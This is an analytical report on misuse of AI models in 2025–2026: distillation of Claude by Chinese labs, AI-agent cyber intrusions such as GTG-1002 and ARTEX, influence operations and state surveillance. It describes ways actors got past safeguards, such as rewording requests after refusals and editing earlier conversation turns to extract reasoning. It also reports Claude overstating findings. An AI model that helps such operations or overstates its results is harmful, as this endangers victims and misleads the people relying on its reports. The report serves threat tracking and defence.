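Anthropic's September totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the table shows each total divided by the number of days in its period, counting May to July as a full 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.64 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 864,000 |
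| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks third by total volume but second by daily rate, at more than three times Moonshot's daily average. At that rate, it would have passed Moonshot's three-month total in 27 days.

This ranking depends on what DeepSeek did during the rest of the period. Its 14 days may have been unusually busy, and if it sent nothing else between May and July, its three-month average would be about 130,000 a day, roughly half of Moonshot's. Alibaba's and Moonshot's true daily rates could also be higher than in the table, since their campaigns may not have run for all 92 days.

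Exchanges also vary in size, from a short question to one step of a long programming session, and they don't always produce training data. Most of the more than three million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went into cleaning up material it had already harvested. Moonshot's volume includes answers it passed on to customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of these. Shared reseller accounts can also put one company's requests in another's total. The table covers only Claude, so a company that mostly targeted GPT or Gemini would look harmless.

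The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so they cannot be added together. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after June 5, at around 2.2 million a day. Alibaba may have sped up that much, but Anthropic may also have later linked more of the earlier traffic to it. Both publications describe the same case, and the record should keep both figures with their dates.

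### What the copiers gain

There is fairly good evidence that these companies obtained Claude's answers on a large scale and by deception. Anthropic can see the accounts and requests, and OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. The joint advisory adds some support, although the agencies presumably relied in part on the developers' data. Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts, including that Moonshot and DeepSeek got past the control that withholds Claude's full reasoning, and that Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned its first.

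The size of the companies' gains is far less clear. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But it does not say how much better any Chinese model became. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the harvested answers, and comparing the two. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results.

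Their behaviour does suggest that they consider the answers valuable, though they could be overestimating that value. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but the model's safeguards made the attempt less effective. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

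The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). That objection may be fair, but it doesn't show how good DeepSeek's models would have been without the data. The companies still needed chips, engineers and a capable student model. Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, which probably helped its research in ways unrelated to imitation.

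In the case record, "access" is well supported for Alibaba because it received the model's answers. "Effect" requires that Alibaba's own model improved as a result, which is plausible but supported only by Anthropic's claim.

Anthropic says that safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. This is true almost by definition for account checks, monitoring and filters, because they surround the teacher model and are not part of its answers. The student model could learn some of the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests if the collected answers included refusals, but someone collecting solutions to programming tasks will get very few. The student's developer can still add its own safeguards, so how dangerous the model is depends on what that developer does. Anthropic warns that such models often have weak safeguards.

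Anthropic makes a more worrying claim about capabilities, that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected answers contained little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, blocking dangerous topics would not solve the problem. The claim rests on Anthropic's own experiments, so independent replication would be very valuable. The White House also warned of lost guardrails in April, but it meant those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with weapons.

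The accusers have obvious interests. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) notes that Chinese models compete with theirs at much lower prices. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs, close the loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips, and make it easier for US companies to share information about threats. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. The April accusation came shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing.

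These interests are a good reason to be careful with words like "attack" and with claims about how far distillation explains Chinese progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the account counts. The charge of a double standard has some force as an argument about what the rules should be. It is not a defense against the accusation of fraud, because people can use fake accounts to carry out a common and neutral technique.

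### Traces, and innocent traffic that looks the same

Stolen access usually shows up first as a sudden rise in use. In one case, a botnet made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). But some thieves first test a key with requests too small to set off an alarm. Signs inside a cloud account include newly enabled AI services, extra keys, and, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, service accounts that someone keeps creating and deleting.

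A product launch or an honest company's agent stuck in a loop can produce the same spike. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thinks this is an especially good time for intruders to hide, because businesses are only beginning to find out how much AI they will use. A company can't recognise abnormal use until it knows its normal level. Comparing the bill with a list of planned projects and asking the key's owner both help.

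For distillation, the three US agencies list activity around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way. They also mention sudden changes in identifying data and unusual ratios of subscription to API use. Each has an innocent counterpart:

| Trace | Innocent traffic that resembles it |
|---|---|
| Use day and night, without pauses | A scheduled agent, or customer service in several time zones |
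| New subscriptions that soon reach their limits | A company giving a whole team accounts on the same day |
| The same instruction in every request | An ordinary app that sends a fixed instruction with each customer's question |
| Very varied questions in large numbers | A benchmark test or an academic study |
| Many accounts behind one network address | An office, a university or a privacy service |
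| Sudden changes in location or device data | Travelling staff, or a legitimate routing service |

Volume per account is of limited use for detecting these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and its reseller network had 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day. Many ordinary customers send more, so a limit low enough to catch Moonshot would also catch many innocent users.

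Developers therefore have to link accounts to each other. Anthropic could attribute the activity of Alibaba's accounts to a single coordinated effort because they shared one fixed instruction. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can ban them together. It can also require users to verify their identity, and it has made it harder for new API accounts to alter earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract Claude's reasoning.

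Google uses defences that make the collected answers less useful for training a student model. The agencies recommend similar steps, including varying the answers, giving less detailed reasoning, and sending suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. Secretly switching models is risky when the only evidence is a pattern of traffic. A developer could mistake a hospital research group running a large benchmark for a distiller. The group could then get worse answers for weeks and publish the results without ever learning of the mistake.

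## Cyber operations run with AI models

Many people who buy or steal access to a frontier model want to use it to break into computer networks. Security analysts call the stages of an intrusion the kill chain, and the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 include uses of a model at every stage.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What a model did in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Looks for flaws, builds malware and fake websites | Searched security products for unknown flaws (GTG-10007) |
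| Reconnaissance | Works out whom and what to attack | Mapped the email and remote-access systems of target organisations (GTG-20006) |
| Initial access | Gets in with a stolen password, a trick or a flaw | Built and ran a phishing platform (GTG-20006) |
| Foothold | Makes sure of getting back in | Registered the attacker's devices with the victim's own systems (GTG-20006) |
| Spread | Gains more powers and reaches more machines | Listed internal machines and moved between them with harvested passwords (GTG-10007) |
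| Theft | Finds valuable data and copies it out | Sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data (GTG-20006) |
| Use | Sells, publishes or ransoms the data | Built a search engine for stolen personal records (GTG-50029) |

Attackers did all of this before they had language models. The cases differ in how much of the work attackers hand over to the models.

### Adviser, operator, orchestrator

In the most limited use, a person asks the model how a system works or has it write some code, then carries out the attack by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses among attackers, as they are among ordinary customers.

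A model acts as an operator when an attacker connects it to tools and it runs commands on the victim's systems. The attacker still picks the targets and directs the work. If the attacker gives the model little more than a goal, it acts as an orchestrator. A lead agent splits the goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents that work in parallel, reads their results and decides what to try next. The agents save notes on targets, passwords and progress so they can resume a campaign where they left off.

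To tell these roles apart, an analyst needs to know whether a person or the model ran the commands, and which of them chose the next step. The model was an adviser if a person did both. It was an operator if it ran the commands but a person chose them or set each task, and an orchestrator if it did both for long stretches.

Operations mix the three degrees. Anthropic puts the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 in the middle of the range because a person made each targeting decision, but the group also ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and emptied victims' cloud storage unattended. The case record should therefore give the highest degree observed and the stages at which it occurred.

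### The extortion campaign of 2025 and GTG-1002

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude harvested credentials, helped decide which data to take, and went through victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. The techniques were ordinary, but one person using an agent did work that would normally take a team.

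Three months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide. The group succeeded in a few cases. According to MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade-press article from the same month, AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points per intrusion. If that held for every target, people made only about 120 to 180 critical decisions in the campaign.

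Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file names that let defenders search their own logs for the same attacker. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results.

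Events in 2026 resolved some of these doubts. Anthropic's September report includes indicators of compromise for several of its cases, and Google, Microsoft and the FBI have since described intrusions run by AI agents, based on their own evidence. It is now hard to argue that operations like GTG-1002 are impossible.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent still comes only from Anthropic, and it is hard to interpret. If an agent tries a thousand passwords, that counts as a thousand actions, while a person's choice of victim counts as one. The share of work done is therefore a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on its human operators, and a tracker should prefer the number of decision points when a report gives one. Anthropic's 2026 report also mentions a "GTG-10002, as previously reported". This is probably the same group under a longer number, so a tracker should not count it as a second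 case.

### Four operations from 2026

GTG-20006 automated the upkeep of its tools. Defenders usually respond to new malware by writing a signature to detect it, and the attacker then has to spend time building something else. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator mostly refined the agents' instructions.

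The group took email from at least eight organisations, exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole a complete development kit for a drone vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi in hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

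Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders write them. The qualification is needed because testing malware against known products shows only whether those products detect the file. A defender may still notice what the malware does once it is running.

One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 used a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In one compromise, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

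These operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a credential gave access to, and let it work out the steps. Anthropic thinks the operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing from. An unusual or badly documented system used to offer a little protection because an intruder had to spend time learning how it worked, but this protection has probably weakened.

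The Changsha group, GTG-10007, used agents around the clock to look for new software flaws. One agent took apart the software of a security product or network device and suggested where it might be vulnerable. The workflow then wrote an attack, tested it on a laboratory copy of the product, and revised it until it worked or the idea failed. Separate workflows scanned for exposed systems and used each round's findings to widen the next search.

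The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic does not say so directly, but the automated workflows probably got those records, since the group did hands-on work only against victims in China.

GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist, had AI agents review code, explore targets and check findings from different AI models against each other. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns.

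The actor then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows from this and earlier thefts, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Much of the harm came from ordinary software engineering. A safeguard that screens only for hacking requests could easily miss a request to build a database search tool.

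### What Google found, from November 2025 to November 2026

Google's reports draw on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and Google's own research, so they provide a partly independent check on Anthropic's account.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malware in active operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to generate code. HONESTCUE, which Google first described in February 2026, requested code to help it avoid detection. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen, then taps or swipes where Gemini instructs.

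Malware of this kind needs a working connection to a model, and a provider that recognises the malware can cut that connection. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, but the malware's developers had prepared for this by making it possible to replace the Gemini key remotely. Google also calls many of these programs experimental.

A tracker should record malware that contacts a model from the victim's machine separately from malware that was only written with AI. LONGSTREAM, which Google links to suspected Russian activity against Ukraine, is of the second kind. It contains harmless code that Google thinks a model wrote as camouflage, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

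In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though they would still have needed valid passwords. Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The exploit code had long teaching comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score, all typical of model output. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also points to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about trust that the software's developer had built into the program's logic. Conventional scanners tend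 to miss such errors and models are fairly good at finding them, so it is plausible, though not proven, that a model found this one.

Google's September report described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. That time includes building the tools, so it isn't directly comparable to the three-hour intrusions in Anthropic's cases.

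On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main finding came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server ran a system called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, then wrote an attack on the old version and launched it. According to Help Net Security, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

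This was the first such case Google had seen, but perhaps not the first anywhere. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described how GTG-50020's agents tested and attacked live web applications without supervision. When a company reports a "first", a tracker should take it to mean the first that company has seen.

This kind of automation is well suited to flaws that already have a fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a Spanish-language account of the November report, explains that a model can concentrate on a limited set of material, such as the release notes and the code before and after the fix. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much wider search. An organisation that installs updates slowly therefore faces more danger from exploit_agent than one that installs them at once.

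Google's count of zero-day exploits is harder to interpret. The monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and the count then jumped to 22 in August. A single month does not establish a trend, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI. AI also produces false alarms. After fixes for two flaws in the PHP programming language came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check them. A count of published exploits could therefore rise sharply even if the number of usable ones did not.

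### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had built its own system for directing agents, but by late 2026 attackers could download such systems. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user states a goal in plain language, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX connects to whichever AI model the user chooses, because it has none of its own.

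The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August. The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies and a commercial version remain available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet. This number indicates how far the tool has spread, but it doesn't measure the number of attackers because security testers also use ARTEX.

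Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the AI hacking tool, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the list also includes North Korean groups. This somewhat weakens the idea that North Korea's absence from Anthropic's published cyber cases meant its hackers used AI less. Criminals have also used ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with the tool.

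The largest published ARTEX case began with ConnectWise, a company whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' computers. In October 2026, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used credentials for a ConnectWise backup application. Many customers had given this application access to their Microsoft 365 environments, so the attackers could sign in as the application without a user's password.

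The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives the same number, from Microsoft, for tenants where the group attempted to sign in. The security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by October 16. A day later, it had found activity at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300. The case record should list over 2,250 tenants under "attempt" and over 300 under "access", with Huntress as the source for the latter.

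It is also unclear how the attackers got the ConnectWise credentials. ARTEX let them use the credentials faster, but the theft, which the rest of the operation depended on, may not have involved AI.

Some other claims about ARTEX need confirmation before being counted. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* reports that attackers who apparently used ARTEX stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA. If true, this would be among the most serious cases so far, but the article also gets the tool's release date wrong, giving 2025 instead of 2026.

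### What people still decide

According to Anthropic, people remain heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the operations and reviewing the agents' results. A spy agency has to tell the model which ministry to target. Extortion requires judging how far to push a victim, and a mistake can expose the criminal. People need to review the results because agents report successes that did not happen.

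But these human tasks are getting narrower. A ShinyHunters affiliate might choose a company and leave the agent to decide which databases were worth taking. The operator of exploit_agent seems to have chosen a type of website, and the software then looked for flaws in whatever applications were popular. In the Changsha group's scans, the results of one round determined the targets of the next. "A human chose the target" is therefore too vague for a tracker, because it could mean that someone picked each machine, each organisation, or just a country and an industry.

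The degree of autonomy is also a poor guide to the damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. By contrast, Storm-0940's automated password guessing targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations between October 10 and 14 and produced more than 151,000 failed logins. Microsoft saw no successful logins, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

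| Operation | Highest degree of AI use | Organisations tried | Known to be breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Orchestrator | About 30 | A few |
| GTG-20006 | Mostly operator | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| GTG-10007 | Orchestrator | Roughly 50 | At least 3 |
| GTG-50029 | Orchestrator | 42 | At least 14 |
| Storm-0940, password guessing | Probably orchestrator | 8 | None |
| Storm-0940, ConnectWise credentials | Orchestrator | More than 2,250 tenants | More than 300 tenants |

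Each reporter counts targets differently, so the numbers are too rough to compare success rates reliably. But GTG-20006, which had the most human direction, breached a larger share of its known targets than GTG-10007, and what it stole was probably more valuable to a state. The hotel WiFi operation needed someone who knew that Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers travel and was prepared to compromise several companies to reach them.

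Autonomy mainly affects how many operations an actor can run at once and how quickly, so it is useful for estimating future volume. The stage an operation reached and the type of victim are better guides to severity. The record should keep autonomy, stage and victim type in separate fields.

### Old methods and new economics

Google's John Hultquist said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new techniques. Anthropic, which has the most alarming cases, also says all the attackers in its cases used familiar methods such as stolen credentials and phishing.

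Several of these actors, including the Changsha group and GTG-50029, found new flaws, but finding new flaws is not a new method of attack. Defenders have dealt with zero-days for decades, and the usual precautions, such as limiting what each account can reach, still reduce the damage.

Anthropic nonetheless argues that AI changes the economics of an attack. An attack is worth attempting when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success would bring in, and *C* is the cost of trying. In an invented example, a small firm's data would earn a criminal $2,000 and one attempt in twenty succeeds, so an attempt is worth $100 on average. That is too little to justify a day of skilled work, but a criminal whose AI agents can make the attempt for $10 will attack this firm and thousands like it. The method is the same in both cases, and the cheaper attack would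 still be profitable if *p* fell by half.

The two views are compatible. If the methods are old, the old defences should work, and they often do. Account lockouts, for example, stopped almost 98 percent of Storm-0940's password guessing. But if the number of attempts rises a hundredfold, a defence that fails one time in a thousand will let through a hundred times as many. Speed also matters, because a security team that usually responds to an alert within half a day will be too late to stop an intruder who needs three hours.

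The economic view predicts that attackers will increasingly go after smaller and poorer victims that were not worth the effort before, but the evidence for it is still incomplete. The FBI reports that ARTEX is good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, which fits the prediction. But most of the named victims in published cases are still governments, banks and technology companies, and small firms rarely appear in threat reports even when they are attacked. Regular counts of victims by size, from insurers or the police, would test the prediction much better than another striking case.

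Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects the shift to go further, with sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of the company's November report, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027. The forecast will be hard to judge unless someone defines "sophisticated" beforehand, since exploit_agent already worked without a person. A reasonable test would be an intrusion at an organisation with competent defences in which agents did everything from choosing the victim to stealing its data, and for which investigators had the attackers' own logs.

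### What victims and providers can each observe

Agent-run attacks are currently noisy, which gives victims one advantage. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and moves from one stage of an attack to the next faster than a person could. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and touch almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security. The agency and Google expect later tools to be quieter. If they are, victims may report fewer AI-run attacks while the attacks become more dangerous.

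Speed doesn't prove that a model was involved. In the ConnectWise sign-ins, Huntress saw the attacker go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, like "a script working from a target list". Ordinary scripts have done this for decades. Adaptation is better evidence of an agent, such as reading an error message and trying something that fits it, but a skilled person with good tools can do that too. Victims can usually only guess how much AI was used unless the attacker's tool leaves a recognisable trace.

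A provider can see much more of how an attacker works than a victim can. Anthropic could read the instructions behind GTG-20006's workflows and see which decisions a person had made, which no victim could have learned from its own logs. But a provider doesn't necessarily know whether a stolen password worked or how much the theft harmed the victim. It has to rely on what victims or the attacker say. For example, the ShinyHunters operators claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reported this only as a claim.

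Providers also see a shrinking share of the activity when attackers can switch models. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, partly because they are cheap. Exploit_agent used several hosted models as well as local ones.

Attackers' mistakes therefore provide some of the best evidence. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server open. Amazon runs decoy systems that look like easy targets. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that these decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work between October 3 and November 5, including a campaign that used stolen AI keys to run its search for more. Decoys are especially useful for tracking because their owner can keep them the same from month to month. A rise in the number of agents attacking them is therefore more likely to reflect a real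 change in activity, at least among attackers careless enough to fall for a decoy.

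## Influence, surveillance and fraud

Influence campaigns, surveillance and scams mostly consist of ordinary office work, such as writing, translating, sorting and chatting, whereas an intrusion run by AI agents involves at least some commands that look suspicious. Such office work used to need a large staff, but a model can now do much of it cheaply in dozens of languages.

### From doctrine file to published article

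An influence operation tries to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Several of the operations Anthropic reported in September 2026 started with a doctrine file, which sets out the mission, talking points, approved sources and words to avoid. The model gets this file in every session, so nobody has to explain the campaign again, and the people producing content don't need to know each other. GTG-84002, an actor Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, reused one such file in hundreds of sessions for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood.

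The operator then needs a persona, such as an invented reporter with a biography and an AI-generated photo. The model turns a topic or a real news story into an article in that persona's voice, and other fake accounts share it. Some operators impersonate a real person instead. In GTG-84006, which Anthropic links to the Iranian opposition group MEK, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist to copy his style. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude.

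GTG-04001 was a Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, Central African Republic, who produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station. The actor supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic ties the actor to Politology, a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

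Claude also managed the staff. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the actor kept that part but gave it a neutral name.

GTG-54002 was a commercial operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It ran about 70 fake news sites, each with its own account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and adapted others from real news, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

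Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm who paid. The articles alone are weak evidence for this, since only 318 of them, less than 4 percent, were about Congo. Better evidence is that most of the fake personas that first followed the network's accounts were tied to Congo.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a third case, involving a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts,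 and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) introduced the six-category scale that investigators usually use to grade how far such operations spread. A breakout happens when people outside the community where the operation planted a message pass it on.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | Posts praising a Kenyan minister, written in batches of 50 (GTG-54004) |
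| Two | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | The French agency's news sites (GTG-54002) |
| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | The Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | None of the cases described here |
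| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led to resignations |

Anthropic put the French agency in Category Two because it found the articles on the network's own sites and accounts, with no sign that anyone else had spread them. It put the Russian operation in Category Four because the content went out daily on FM radio and local news outlets carried it. The Category Four rating is less clear-cut because the radio station was part of the operation, so a broadcast there isn't really a breakout in Nimmo's sense. The best support for the rating is that other outlets carried the content.

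Anthropic also seems to have graded two operations too high by placing them in Category Three. It found the UAE-linked campaign and the Bangladeshi fake-news operation on several platforms but reported no clear spread to new communities, which would be Category Two under Nimmo's definition. A tracker should therefore record who gave each grade and why. It should also record the date, because an operation can move up and down the scale.

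A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI gave a low Category Four to an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader because some Argentinian news sites had published its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. It rated Rybar's posts Category Three, although some had tens of thousands of views.

The scale doesn't measure persuasion either. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. Nimmo considers it impractical to measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, so he measures spread instead. This is a reasonable choice for an investigator, as long as readers don't take a Category Four rating as proof that the operation changed minds.

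### High output and few readers

Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The Chinese police user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3 percent, got more than 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the unit's own report, but officials have little reason to understate their success to superiors. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more campaigns from China, about data centres and tariffs, and put the activity in Category One.

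The best evidence on what makes a post succeed comes from seven posts that a user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write in response to one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One was viewed more than 150,000 times on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another was viewed 57 times on an account with 827. AI made the posts easy to produce, but the audience came from the accounts. Anthropic likewise found that content had the widest genuine reach where Russian state media distributed it.

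The number of articles is therefore a poor indicator of danger. View counts can also mislead, because operators fake them. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian elections (GTG-84005) received a request for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account. An operator's access to a radio station, a newspaper or a popular account is a much better indicator.

The low engagement partly reflects how these cases come to light. AI developers often catch an operation while it is still being built, and they can't follow it closely after publication. They also have an interest in reporting that they stopped it early.

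Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others. The Chinese police user described posting a fake obituary of a living dissident and filing thousands of false complaints against another, Hui Bo. X restricted Hui's account, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. The UAE-linked actor wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching a few diplomats can be enough. Anthropic says in its summary that such testimony was delivered, but in its case study it says it could not confirm that any of it reached its intended audience, so the record should not list it as a success.

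Harm to the people an operation targets therefore needs its own entry, separate from the Breakout grade.

### Surveillance with fewer analysts

Governments use models to read and sort what other people write. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs operation (GTG-14020) that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The template for each file had a place for leverage that officials could use against the person. According to Anthropic, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts.

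In a related group of Chinese cases (GTG-14021), a city's cyber police used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or stopping someone from filing a complaint. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. A state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

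Two linked units in Iran (GTG-34007) worked, Anthropic believes, for paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that singled out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. In Mali, the consultant who built the national phone surveillance platform had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform can also recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards.

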